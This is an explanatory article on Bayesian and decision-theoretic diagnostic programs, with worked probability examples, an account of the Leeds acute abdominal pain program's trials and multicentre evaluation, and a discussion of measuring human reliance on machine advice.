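# Decision-theoretic diagnostic systems in medicine, spaceflight and computing, and what their use shows about machine advice

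## Diagnosis as a decision under uncertainty

A decision-theoretic diagnostic system is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible cause of a problem is, given what someone has observed. It then weighs how harmful different mistakes would be and recommends what to do or observe next. From the 1960s on, researchers built such programs for congenital heart disease, acute abdominal pain and diseases of the lymph nodes, and later for spacecraft systems and office printers. The builders often called them normative expert systems. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) traces the word "normative" to decision analysts and psychologists, who distinguish how people behave when they follow the rules of decision theory (normative behaviour) from how they behave without them (descriptive behaviour). The case for these programs is that experts make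 mistakes when they reason from uncertain evidence, and a program that imitates an expert tends to copy those mistakes.

Several of these programs, when tested on their own, diagnosed at least as well as specialists. But they only advise a surgeon, pathologist or flight controller, who makes the decision and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. The central question about these systems is therefore whether accurate advice makes its users more accurate, and by how much. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), Henrion, Breese and Horvitz looked back on the first medical programs and concluded that superior diagnosis alone had not been enough to win acceptance. They suspected that poor interfaces and a general neglect of how practitioners work were part of the reason.

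### Probabilities from evidence

One example can illustrate most of the theory. A pathologist has examined a lymph node and narrowed the diagnosis to two diseases. Mononucleosis, a benign infection, has probability 0.9, and Hodgkin's disease, a malignancy that can resemble it, has probability 0.1. The case and all the other figures used with it below are invented, although Heckerman and colleagues use the same two diseases and probabilities to make a related point.

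These are prior probabilities, meaning that they describe the pathologist's belief before the next finding comes in. The posterior probability is the belief afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F)

The probability of disease D given finding F equals the probability of F in people with D, times the prior probability of D, divided by the overall probability of F. The overall probability of F is the sum of P(F | D) × P(D) over all the candidate diseases.

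Suppose a test is positive in 90% of Hodgkin's cases and 20% of mononucleosis cases. Among 1,000 patients like this one, 100 have Hodgkin's disease, of whom 90 test positive, and 900 have mononucleosis, of whom 180 test positive. So 90 of the 270 positives have Hodgkin's disease, and a positive result raises its probability from 10% to 33%. A negative result lowers it to 10 in 730, or 1.4%. The calculation is quicker with odds. A positive result is 4.5 times as probable in Hodgkin's disease as in mononucleosis (90% against 20%), and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 1 to 2, which is again 33%.

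Bayes' theorem lets experts supply the probabilities they find easier to estimate. According to Heckerman and colleagues, most physicians would rather estimate how often a disease produces a finding than how strongly a finding points to a disease. The first estimate also tends to hold better across groups of patients, because it reflects how the disease works, while the second changes with how common the rival explanations are. Where nobody has counted cases, the builders of these programs ask an expert for a subjective probability, a number for the expert's degree of belief. The theorem applies in the same way to subjective probabilities and to those from case counts, and Henrion and colleagues point out that it can combine the expert's judgement with data as they arrive.

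### The simple-Bayes model

Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, proposed treating diagnosis as a decision under uncertainty, at a time when few clinicians knew probability theory and most thought of a computer as a rare machine for obscure calculations. *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, a commentary by Fieschi and Gouvernet forty years later, sets out the three steps of their scheme. Symbolic logic first picks out the diagnoses compatible with the findings. Bayes' theorem then gives each one a probability, which produces what physicians call a differential diagnosis. Finally, the physician chooses the action with the greatest expected utility. Ledley and Lusted thought that medical textbooks already held the probabilities of symptoms given diseases, but the priors depend on place, season and the kind of patient a practice attracts,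 so each practitioner would have to estimate them and keep them up to date.

The obstacle is the quantity of numbers. If a patient may have any combination of n diseases, and there are m possible findings, a full description needs 2ⁿ × (2ᵐ − 1) conditional probabilities. For ten diseases and twenty findings that is over a billion. The simple-Bayes model avoids the explosion with two assumptions: the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases, and once the disease is known, no finding changes the probability of any other. The probabilities of the separate findings can then simply be multiplied:

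P(D | F₁, …, Fₘ) = P(D) × P(F₁ | D) × … × P(Fₘ | D) / S

where S is the sum of the same product over every disease on the list. Ten diseases and twenty findings now need 209 numbers.

In an early application, *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (1961), Warner, Toronto and colleagues built a table of 50 findings against 33 diagnoses for patients with suspected congenital heart disease. They included a normal heart as a diagnosis because a tenth of the patients referred to their laboratory had one. They chose the field partly because catheterisation or surgery could later show whether a diagnosis was right. Their figures came from published series, the records of 1,035 patients and, for rare defects, estimates based on how the defect affects the circulation. When a finding was absent, they multiplied by 1 − P(F | D), so that its absence also counted as evidence. They expected disease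 frequencies and patients' ages to differ between populations but the other figures to stay constant between laboratories, an assumption that matters a good deal when a program moves to a new hospital.

Warner and colleagues knew that the independence assumption was the weak point. They left clubbing of the fingers off their list because it turns up in the same patients as severe cyanosis (blue skin from lack of oxygen), and counting both would inflate the probability of every disease that causes them. The pathologist's case shows how large the error can be. Suppose the laboratory reports one test twice, under two names. If the result is positive, a simple-Bayes program multiplies the odds by 4.5 twice and puts the probability of Hodgkin's disease at 69%, when the right answer is still 33%. If the result is negative, the program gives 0.2% instead of 1.4%. Real findings seldom duplicate each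 other completely, but many overlap, and a longer list leaves more room for overlap. Critics called the scheme "Idiot's Bayes". The other assumption fails whenever a patient has two illnesses at once, a limit that Fieschi and Gouvernet also stress.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network keeps the probability theory and drops the blanket assumptions. It is a graph in which each node stands for an uncertain variable and each arrow for a direct dependence, with no loops that follow the arrows back to their start. For each variable, someone specifies its probabilities given its parents, the variables whose arrows lead into it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product:

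P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The missing arrows matter most, because each one represents an independence assumption that reduces the number of probabilities an expert has to supply. Simple-Bayes is the special case in which a single disease node points to every finding and there are no other arrows. For the test reported twice, the modeller adds an arrow from the first report to the second. If the first report is positive, the second is certain to be positive whichever disease the patient has, so it leaves the probability of Hodgkin's disease at 33%.

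Networks can also handle several causes at once. Henrion and colleagues give the example of a person who sneezes and may have a cold, an allergy or both. Seeing a cat in the room makes the allergy more probable, which makes the cold less probable, even though cats have no effect on colds. This is called explaining away, and a simple-Bayes model of a single disease cannot represent two causes that might be present together. A common shortcut, the noisy-OR, requires the expert to give only one number per cause, whereas a full table requires one for every combination of causes. If a cold alone produces sneezing with probability p₁ and an allergy alone with probability p₂, and the two act independently, then together they produce it with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

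The drawback is that exact calculation in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But many useful networks are tractable. Henrion and colleagues cite one for neuromuscular disorders, with about 1,000 variables, in which a program could work from findings back to causes in under five seconds.

### From probabilities to a decision

None of this yet tells the pathologist what to report. For that, decision theory needs a utility for every combination of diagnosis and true disease, a number for how good or bad the outcome would be. The expected utility of a diagnosis a is the average over the possible diseases, weighted by their probabilities:

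EU(a) = Σ P(D) × u(a, D)

The rule is to choose the diagnosis with the highest expected utility or, equivalently, the lowest expected loss. In the invented case, a correct diagnosis has a loss of 0. Diagnosing mononucleosis when the patient has Hodgkin's disease has a loss of 300, because a malignancy goes untreated. The opposite error has a loss of 20, because the patient gets harsh treatment unnecessarily. The expected loss is 0.1 × 300 = 30 for a diagnosis of mononucleosis and 0.9 × 20 = 18 for Hodgkin's disease, so Hodgkin's disease is the better decision even though it is less probable.

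It remains so as long as the probability of Hodgkin's disease is above 20 / (20 + 300), or 6.25%, where the two expected losses are equal. The threshold falls as the losses become more lopsided. Heckerman and colleagues mention syphilis, for which a probability of one in a thousand may justify antibiotics, because the drugs do little harm and the untreated disease is very harmful.

The same arithmetic puts a price on further evidence. The value of information is the expected loss of the best decision now, minus the expected loss of the best decision after seeing the result, averaged over the results that might come:

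VI = min L(a) − Σ P(r) × min L(a | r)

Here L is expected loss, r ranges over the possible test results, and "min" means choosing the decision a with the lowest expected loss in each situation. The test comes back positive 27% of the time. Hodgkin's disease then has a probability of one third and is still the better diagnosis, with an expected loss of 13.3. The result is negative the other 73% of the time, and the better diagnosis becomes mononucleosis, with an expected loss of 4.1. The weighted average is 6.6, compared with 18 without the test, so the test is worth 18 − 6.6 = 11.4 units. The net value of information is this figure minus the money, pain and delay the test involves, and the test is not worth doing if these total more than 11.4. Even a perfect test could be worth no more than 18, because it could only remove the expected loss that exists without it.

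An accurate test is still worthless if none of its possible results would change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, turned this into a rule for doctors with two probability thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and tests only if it is between them. If the invented test were free, the thresholds would be about 1.5% and 35%, and any cost would narrow the range between them.

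A second patient is identical to the first except that she dreads needless treatment twice as much, so a false diagnosis of Hodgkin's disease has a disutility of 40.

| | First patient (false Hodgkin's call costs 20) | Second patient (costs 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Call it mononucleosis | 30 | 30 |
| Call it Hodgkin's disease | 18 | 36 |
| Test first, then decide | 6.6 | 10.2 |
| Value of the test before its cost | 11.4 | 19.8 |
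| Threshold for calling Hodgkin's disease | 6.25% | 11.8% |

Without the test, the best diagnosis changes to mononucleosis, although the tissue and the probabilities are the same. Heckerman and colleagues conclude that a diagnostic program should use the patient's utilities, since the pathologist only provides information. That standard is hard to meet, because questioning every patient about every possible outcome would take far too long. The table suggests a way round this, since both patients should have the test unless it is costly, and both should then act on its result in the same way. The builders of Pathfinder, a program for lymph-node pathology that used their own expert's utilities, noticed a similar pattern and let the program recommend observations but never a diagnosis.

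Choosing the best series of tests is harder than calculating the value of one test, because each result can change which test is worth doing next, and there are more than 2ⁿ possible strategies for n unobserved features. In 1968, Gorry and Barnett introduced the usual shortcut, which is to evaluate each test as if it were the last, do the best one, and then repeat the process. This can miss tests that are useful only in combination. For example, a weaker test for the first patient might be negative in 60% of Hodgkin's cases and 80% of mononucleosis cases. One negative result lowers the probability of Hodgkin's disease only to 7.7%, which is still above the threshold, so the test alone has no value. Two independent tests of this kind, both negative, lower it to 5.9% and change the decision, which makes the pair worth about 0.7 units. Gorry and Barnett found that the shortcut did little harm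 to the accuracy of their own heart-disease program.

### Three measures of success

Evaluations of these programs commonly count correct answers instead of measuring expected loss. In the invented case, a pathologist who always answers "mononucleosis" is right nine times in ten, but serves the first patient worse than a colleague who always answers "Hodgkin's disease". There are three things to measure, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

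Program-alone accuracy is how often a program's output is right when it is scored directly, without a user's judgment in between. Researchers measure it by running the program on cases whose true diagnosis is known, for example from surgery or a later test. In 1963, Toronto, Veasy and Warner did this in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* and compared the program with three physicians. Such studies are relatively cheap, but if skilled observers supply the findings, they can overstate how accurate the program would be with less skilled ones. Heckerman and colleagues note that pathologists make mistakes both in reading features under the microscope and in combining the evidence. Correct calculation fixes only the second kind of mistake.

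Aided accuracy is how often a person is right when working with the program. Measuring it requires real users, and showing that the program helped requires comparing their results with those of similar users, or with their own, on comparable cases without it. Otherwise, easier cases or improvement with practice could be mistaken for a benefit of the program.

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the advice, right or wrong, and it explains why the first two figures differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a doctor alone gets 70 of 100 cases right and a program gets 90. They agree on 72 cases, 66 of them correctly. Of the 28 on which they disagree, the program is right in 24 and the doctor in 4. After seeing the advice, the doctor switches to the program's answer in 12 of the 24 cases where it is right and 1 of the 4 where it is wrong, and ends with 81 right, up from 70.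 Adopting every answer the program gave would have scored 90, and switching only when the program was right would have scored 94.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises the common practice of having people decide only once, with the advice in view, and counting every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. By that count, the doctor over-relied on the program in 7 of its 10 errors. But in 6 of those 7 cases the doctor had already made the same mistake unaided, so the advice led to only one new error. A study needs the person's answers both before and after the advice to distinguish errors the advice led to from those the person had already made.

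In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability of following the recommendation. They distinguish the loss from following it too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell different kinds of case apart, and measure both against the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent experiments, found three competing concepts of reliance in use, so a rate of "over-reliance" in one study may not mean the same thing in another.

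Reliance on wrong advice is especially hard to observe in ordinary use because a good program is seldom wrong. A program that is right nine times in ten makes only ten errors per hundred cases, and the user would have made some of those errors anyway. To measure automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag, researchers need either a very large trial or deliberately planted errors.

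## The Leeds program for acute abdominal pain, 1969–1974

From 1969 on, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his team at the University of Leeds applied the simple-Bayes model to emergency surgery. Their program helped doctors diagnose acute abdominal pain, defined as pain that began within the past week and has no known cause yet. Hasman, in the 1999 commentary *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, called it one of the first diagnostic programs that doctors used in practice and the first to be evaluated thoroughly.

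Acute abdominal pain suited the method because patients with it arrive all the time, a handful of diseases accounts for nearly all cases, and doctors diagnose it mainly from symptoms and physical signs. An operation then often shows whether they were right. The diagnosis is also difficult, and mistakes can harm patients. Waiting too long to operate risks a perforated (burst) appendix, while operating too readily leads to negative laparotomies, in which the surgeon opens the abdomen and finds nothing wrong. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, give typical rates of 25% for negative laparotomies and up to 20% for perforations.

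### How the program worked

The doctor examined the patient and recorded the history and physical signs on a structured form, in ordinary English. A research assistant then entered the answers into the computer. According to Hasman, the team had checked every possible item for observer variation, meaning differences in how doctors interpret the same sign. They dropped the items on which doctors differed most and wrote precise definitions for the rest.

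Using the records of 600 earlier patients, the program calculated a probability for each of seven categories:

- appendicitis
- cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder)
- obstruction of the small bowel
- pancreatitis
- perforated peptic ulcer
- diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the large bowel)
- non-specific abdominal pain

The last category is for patients whose pain settles without anyone finding a cause, or whose operation reveals nothing. The team also used it for a few patients with minor conditions that needed no surgery, such as urinary infections.

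The program's probabilities came from counting how often each finding occurred in past patients with each diagnosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pain had moved to the lower right of the abdomen in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of those with non-specific pain, and that releasing pressure on the abdomen hurt 70% of the first group and 20% of the second. The likelihood ratios are then 4 and 3.5. If 28% of all patients have appendicitis and 49% have non-specific pain, as in the team's first trial, a patient with both findings has odds of 28/49 × 4 × 3.5, or 8 to 1, in favour of appendicitis over non-specific pain. The program did the same for all seven categories and all the findings on the form, then scaled the results to add up to 100%.

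The two signs probably overlap, which would make the true odds lower, but a program can overstate a probability and still rank the right disease first. Researchers later tried several methods on 1,270 cases of abdominal pain with a suspected gynaecological cause, and those that allowed for interactions between findings were not significantly more accurate than simple-Bayes. Hasman writes that differences in performance among the early diagnostic programs depended less on the method than on how relevant the data were.

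The printout listed only the probabilities. The program contained no utilities, and de Dombal's team left treatment to the clinician, so it covered only the first half of what a full decision-theoretic system does. The team compared the program to a stethoscope. Sometimes the sounds confirm what the doctor already thinks. Sometimes they are hard to interpret or conflict with the rest of the case, and the doctor is free to disregard them. In some cases they lead the doctor to look for further evidence and so to the right diagnosis. The team argued that nobody speaks of a stethoscope making a diagnosis, and that it made no more sense to speak of the computer that way. The doctor needed to know nothing about computing except that the program could be wrong.

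The comparison with a stethoscope describes well who was in charge, but a stethoscope gives the doctor a new observation, whereas the program only recombined observations the doctor had already made. A doctor who disagrees with the printout has to judge whether they or the program combined the same evidence better, and confidence is a poor guide to that. Hasman cites a study of a program for treating fractures in which residents were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses before they consulted it, but fewer than 60% of those diagnoses were correct.

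### The trial of 1971

From January to December 1971, the team ran the program alongside the normal work of the professorial surgical unit at Leeds General Infirmary. They tried to include every emergency patient admitted with abdominal pain that had lasted less than a week, and ended up with 304. They excluded very few, among them an unconscious patient and a two-week-old baby, neither of whom could give a history. For each patient, they entered the findings from the first examination by the registrar, a surgeon partway through specialist training. They withheld the program's output from the clinical team so that it would not affect treatment, and later compared the program's and the clinicians' diagnoses with the final one.

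The program gave the highest probability to the right category in 279 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%. Registrars were right 77.0% of the time and house surgeons, the most junior doctors on the unit, 72.2%. A doctor who answered "non-specific" every time would have been right 49% of the time. The Leeds surgeons do not seem to have been unusually weak at diagnosis, since the man who wrote a leading textbook on the acute abdomen had put his own accuracy at around 70%.

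Consultants and senior registrars saw only some of the patients, so in many cases the "most senior clinician" was the registrar, and the 79.6% does not measure what a group of consultants could do. But the senior clinician often saw the patient some hours after the registrar had recorded the findings, when the signs had become clearer. The team thought this biased the comparison against the program.

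The program's score also depends on how one counts its 25 errors. In 15 cases it put the wrong category first. In two more the doctors could not agree on the findings, so nobody could enter any data. The other eight patients had conditions that were not on the program's list, including bleeding ovarian cysts, a perforated bowel cancer and a ruptured haematoma of the spleen. Leaving out the last two groups, ten cases in all, would raise the program's accuracy to 94.9%, but the team preferred the lower figure because a hospital cannot know in advance that a patient has one of the seven listed diseases.

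Those eight patients all needed urgent surgery, and their cases show a danger in any closed list of diagnoses. The probabilities have to add up to 100% over the seven categories, so a patient bleeding from the spleen gets a complete set of probabilities for diseases she does not have, and the printout may look normal. The senior clinicians correctly diagnosed only one of the eight, but a surgeon can at least suspect that a case is unusual, whereas this program had no category for unusual cases.

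### Appendicitis and non-specific pain

More than three-quarters of the patients had either appendicitis, for which surgeons usually operate, or non-specific pain, for which they usually wait. The right-hand column shows the team's estimate of what would have happened if the surgeons had always followed the program.

| | Most senior clinician | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis correctly diagnosed (85 patients) | 75 | 84 |
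| Non-specific pain diagnosed as appendicitis (149 patients) | 27 | 6 |
| Negative laparotomies | Over 20 | 6 |
| Appendicitis operations delayed by more than eight hours | 6 | 0 |

The program would have reduced both needless and delayed operations, so its advantage over the clinicians does not depend on counting the two errors as equally harmful. Normally a surgeon can reduce one only by accepting more of the other, because operating at a lower probability of appendicitis means fewer delays but more needless operations. Caution alone cannot explain the clinicians' 27 false alarms, since they also missed more of the real cases than the program did.

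A wider set of studies did not show this double advantage. Liu and colleagues found thirteen studies that allowed a direct comparison between unaided doctors and decision tools for abdominal pain, including programs like this one. The tools' false-positive rate was 0.62 times that of the doctors. Their false-negative rate, the share of real cases they missed, was 1.34 times the doctors', although the confidence interval (0.93 to 1.93) includes no difference. The reviewers concluded that such tools could help confirm appendicitis but not rule it out.

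On average, the program assigned the eventual diagnosis a probability of 84.7%. De Dombal's team inferred that when the program was wrong, its second choice was usually right, but the average does not establish this. If the program assigned the right disease an average probability of 92% in the cases it got right, those cases alone would account for almost all of the 84.7%, and the true disease could have had a probability close to zero in the rest.

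### What the design could show

Because the team withheld the program's output, it could not influence the operations that later supplied many of the final diagnoses, so the trial was a clean test of the program's own accuracy. The program also worked from the registrars' findings, so its lead over them came from how it combined the evidence, not from better observation. The final diagnoses used to judge accuracy were weakest in the non-specific category, which covered half the patients. Many of these patients were labelled non-specific because they got better, so a mild appendicitis that settled by itself would have been counted as non-specific pain.

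The same precaution means that the trial could not measure how accurately registrars diagnosed with the computer's help, since none of them could follow or dismiss the printout. The team knew this, and wrote that their system might help clinicians reach their own diagnoses but was not a system of computer diagnosis. They expected it to be useful in practice in a small percentage of cases. For decades, researchers studying abdominal pain continued to neglect the question of whether decision tools helped doctors. Liu and colleagues searched the literature up to 2003 and found 32 eligible studies of the accuracy of decision tools, but only two of the accuracy of doctors who used them.

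A trial in one unit, run by the people who built the program, is also likely to overstate its accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared studies by their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times higher when researchers tested a tool where it had been developed than when they tested it at an independent centre. It was three times higher when the developers did the evaluation. A tool that correctly classifies 90% of patients with a disease and 90% of those without it has a diagnostic odds ratio of 81. Dividing that ratio by eight lowers both percentages to about 76%. This is below what the Leeds clinicians achieved on their own, although their figure was for accuracy across several diseases, so the two are not strictly comparable.

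### Counted and estimated probabilities

Collecting hundreds of case records is slow, so several researchers proposed asking experienced doctors for the probabilities instead. In 1972, D. J. Leaper and others in the Leeds group tested this idea on 472 patients, running the program once with probabilities from real cases and once with estimates from six clinicians. Hasman reports that the program performed significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates, and that the group concluded that large surveys of real patients were still necessary.

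When a program relies on an expert's subjective probabilities, errors in those estimates carry through to its answer. In the invented example above, a clinician who overestimated both likelihood ratios by a factor of two would turn odds of 8 to 1 into 32 to 1. With ten findings, errors of that size in the same direction would multiply the odds by about a thousand. The Leeds comparison suggests that doctors' estimates of how often a disease produces a finding can be too inaccurate to substitute for real data, even though this is the kind of estimate most doctors prefer to give.

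Part of the program's lead over the clinicians must have come from the 600 case records, because the program did worse when it used the doctors' own probability estimates instead. If the doctors had known the right probabilities and only combined them badly, the program would have done just as well with their estimates.

It is less clear how far this applies elsewhere. The test involved six clinicians and mostly common complaints, for which a busy hospital can collect hundreds of cases in a couple of years. For a rare disease, there may be no useful count to compare an estimate with, and builders must then choose between using an expert's estimates and having no program. The builders of Pathfinder, the lymph-node program, faced that choice a decade later.

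### Gains that faded after the trial

The trial continued until August 1972 and included 552 patients. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks published the results in 1974. The program's accuracy was 91.5% and the senior clinicians' was 81.2%, much as before. But the surgeons' diagnoses improved markedly during the trial. The proportion of appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and the rate of negative laparotomies dropped sharply. After the trial ended, both rates rose back towards their earlier levels.

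If the surgeons had only become quicker to operate, perforations would have fallen but negative laparotomies would have risen. Because both rates fell, either the surgeons (or whoever sent them patients) must have become better at telling which patients needed surgery, or the patients must have become easier to diagnose. A steady improvement in surgical care over those years would not explain the reversal when the trial ended, so something about the trial itself probably helped.

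De Dombal and colleagues suggested two causes besides the program's direct use as an aid. One was constant feedback, which gives surgeons regular chances to notice and correct mistakes. The other was the discipline of communicating with the computer. A doctor filling in a form with defined terms has to ask every question and look for every sign on it, including those a tired registrar might skip. Hasman also reports that using the form seemed to improve clinicians' performance, probably because they collected more of the relevant information.

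Surgeons who had learned from feedback should have kept at least some of their skill for a while afterwards, whereas the effect of a compulsory form should have disappeared as soon as nobody had to fill it in. The rapid reversal therefore fits the form explanation somewhat better, but it does not rule out learning, because junior surgeons move on to other posts and those who had learned the most may have left.

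The sociologist Marc Berg used the Leeds program as one of his cases in a 1997 book on decision support in medicine. *Rationalizing medical work*, Monteiro's review of the book, summarises Berg's argument that people adjust a tool and their existing work to each other until both have changed. Some of this happened at Leeds, where the team removed questions that doctors answered inconsistently and the doctors learned to examine patients in the order and vocabulary of the form. This would help explain why the surgeons' results slipped when the trial ended, since the way of working that had produced them ended too. Berg's account describes this process but cannot show how much of the fall in perforations came from it.

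The trial could not exclude other explanations. The surgeons knew that researchers were recording and scoring each diagnosis, and people often take more care when someone is checking. The starting rate of 36% is also well above the 20% that Liu and colleagues mention, so the trial may have begun after an unusually bad spell, in which case some improvement would have followed anyway. The numbers were probably small too, since the unit saw 85 cases of appendicitis in the first eleven months, and 4% of the cases in about three months would be a single patient. Some appendices also perforate before the patient reaches hospital, so the rate can change if family doctors refer patients earlier or later. The program's advice is the least likely explanation for any improvement in 1971, because the surgeons did not see the output when making their decisions.

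To separate these causes, researchers would have to give some doctors only the form, others the form with feedback, and others the whole program, and compare them with doctors who had none of these. A later study of 16,737 patients in several hospitals found large improvements after the program was introduced, but it compared only results before and after, so it could not separate the causes either. Liu and colleagues found only one eligible randomised trial, with 5,193 patients and three combinations of decision support. Doctors with support admitted fewer patients to hospital, but there was no evidence of a difference in perforations or negative laparotomies. Separating the causes matters in practice because a hospital can use the form without the computer. The reviewers calculated that, under their assumptions, a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer-based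 tool.

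## The Leeds program in other hospitals, 1975–1993

The 1971 trial had shown that the program could diagnose accurately in the unit that built it. Nobody yet knew whether it would do as well elsewhere, or whether doctors who saw its output would diagnose better. By the early 1980s it ran on desktop computers such as the Commodore PET and the Apple IIe, so ordinary hospitals could use it. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported the largest test, in eight English hospitals from Sunderland to Brighton. De Dombal co-wrote the paper, and his group in Leeds analysed the data. Much of the test also took place in Leeds, where two of the eight hospitals supplied 41% of the patients.

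### The multicentre study of 1986

More than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients took part. The hospitals recorded 4,075 patients in a baseline period before they had the system and 12,662 in a test period while they used it. Four hospitals set out to repeat earlier experiments, with about a year of baseline and two years of testing. The other four also compared different parts of the package. Doctors filled in a structured form, and the program compared each new patient with a database of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. The original version's database had a tenth as many patients.

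The researchers followed every patient until discharge or death and took the discharge diagnosis as the right answer. They scored the first doctor to see the patient, who was a house surgeon in four hospitals and a senior house officer in the rest. Both are junior grades, below the registrars whose findings had gone into the program in 1971.

| | Baseline | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
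| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| First doctor missed a condition needing emergency surgery | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Appendix already perforated at operation, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Negative laparotomies per year | 313 | 174 |
| Necessary surgery delayed by 24 hours, or life otherwise put at risk | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

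As in the first Leeds trial, perforations and needless operations both fell. Patients with non-specific pain also went home sooner, after 3.3 days on average instead of 4.0. Adams and colleagues estimated that the eight hospitals had avoided 278 laparotomies and 8,516 nights in hospital over two years.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The paper's abstract lists a 22% fall in mortality among the improvements, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). If the true death rates had been equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Deaths linked to a serious error of management did fall significantly, from 0.17% to 0.04% (p = 0.04), but there were only about seven such deaths in the baseline period and five in the test period, which had three times as many patients.

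The program's own diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases it analysed that had a known final diagnosis (3,911 of 5,739). Doctors had left out some patients whose diagnosis they thought obvious, and including them raised the figure to just over 70%. The program's accuracy in Leeds in 1971 had been 91.8%.

Doctors completed 77.3% of the forms the study required. Where the researchers encouraged doctors to get the computer's opinion at once, someone obtained it in 75.1% of possible cases. The doctors ran the program themselves in only 44.5%, and a research assistant ran it in the others. Of the 76 users who answered a survey after the trial, nearly all thought the system had affected their practice, but 30% complained that it took too long when they were busy.

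The computer's advice on individual patients cannot explain all of the improvement. The computer gave an opinion on about 5,750 patients, or 45% of those in the test period. If those opinions had caused the whole rise of 19.7 points in the first doctors' accuracy, accuracy among the patients concerned would have had to rise by more than 43 points, to 89%. That is far above the program's own accuracy of 68.2%.

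### The weakness of comparing before with after

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of a new system with the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods. A hospital may have appointed better surgeons, changed its admissions policy or started to pay more attention to abdominal pain. Adams and colleagues checked that the patients' ages, diagnoses and rate of arrival were similar in both periods, and they found much the same trends in each hospital. Changes particular to one hospital are therefore unlikely to explain the results. Causes common to all the hospitals still could, such as their taking part in a study in which researchers scored their diagnoses.

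Part of the gain may also have come from record-keeping. The researchers counted a missing diagnosis as wrong, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor gave no diagnosis fell from 14.0% to 2.0%. A doctor who has to fill in a form is probably more likely to commit to an answer. Among patients who did get a first diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 53% to 67%, which is still a large gain but a third smaller than the headline one.

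The standard for judging a diagnosis correct was also less reliable than in 1971, when the team kept the program's output from the clinicians. In the multicentre study, the doctors who decided the discharge diagnosis could have seen the printout or heard about it. This matters little for appendicitis, because a pathologist can examine the appendix. There is no such check for non-specific pain, so the initial and discharge diagnoses could have come to agree more often without either becoming more accurate.

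Senior doctors also became better at catching mistakes. Consultation and further investigation corrected 26.9% of wrong first diagnoses in the baseline period and 37.0% in the test period. Adams and colleagues thought better work by the first doctor had made the seniors' task easier. The figure would also have risen if the whole department had become more careful for any reason, and comparing two periods cannot separate these explanations.

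### Forms, computers and feedback

The four hospitals that compared parts of the package divided 112 doctors into four groups. One group used only the structured forms. The others used the forms with personal computers, with feedback on their own diagnostic performance, or with both.

Forms alone raised the first doctors' accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors with forms and computers reached 64.8%. In the group with all three ingredients, every hospital averaged at least 68%. Using logistic regression, the researchers estimated that forms and computers separately contributed about the same amount.

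The evidence for the form's effect is weaker in one respect than the evidence for the computer's, although people often cite these results to show that the form produced most of the improvement. Every group in the test period used the form, so its 11 points come from a comparison with the earlier baseline and are subject to all the doubts just described. The computer's 8 points come from comparing groups of doctors who worked during the same period. Even so, each group had only about 28 doctors, so a few unusually good ones could have moved its average. Doctors without a computer may also have picked up habits from colleagues in the same hospital who had one, which would make the computer's effect look smaller.

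A much smaller experiment found a larger effect of forms. *Acute abdominal pain* (1987), a report on diagnosis by people without medical qualifications, compared junior doctors with medical students in their first clinical year with no surgical experience. The doctors were right in 51% of 70 cases without a structured history form and in 69% of 65 cases with one. The students, using the computer program, were right in 69.5% of 46 cases. The program therefore brought the students up to the level of junior doctors who had a form, although with so few cases the students' true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 56% to 83%. The students also had to collect the findings the program required, so their result combines the benefits of a checklist and a calculation.

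The effect of feedback is harder to establish. In the multicentre study, doctors with forms, computers and feedback did at least three points better than those with forms and computers only, but a few unusually good doctors could have produced a gap that small. The first Leeds trial does not isolate the effect of feedback, because it combined feedback with the form.

### Sutton's tests in Scotland

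In 1989, Graham Sutton published two papers that challenged the case for computer diagnosis. One, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a Bayesian program for abdominal pain called CAD-A, and an amended version, on 6,962 cases in three Scottish hospitals chosen to represent a range of practice. CAD-A was right in 48% to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and the amended version in 56% to 62%. The clinicians were right in 65% of cases at all three hospitals. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

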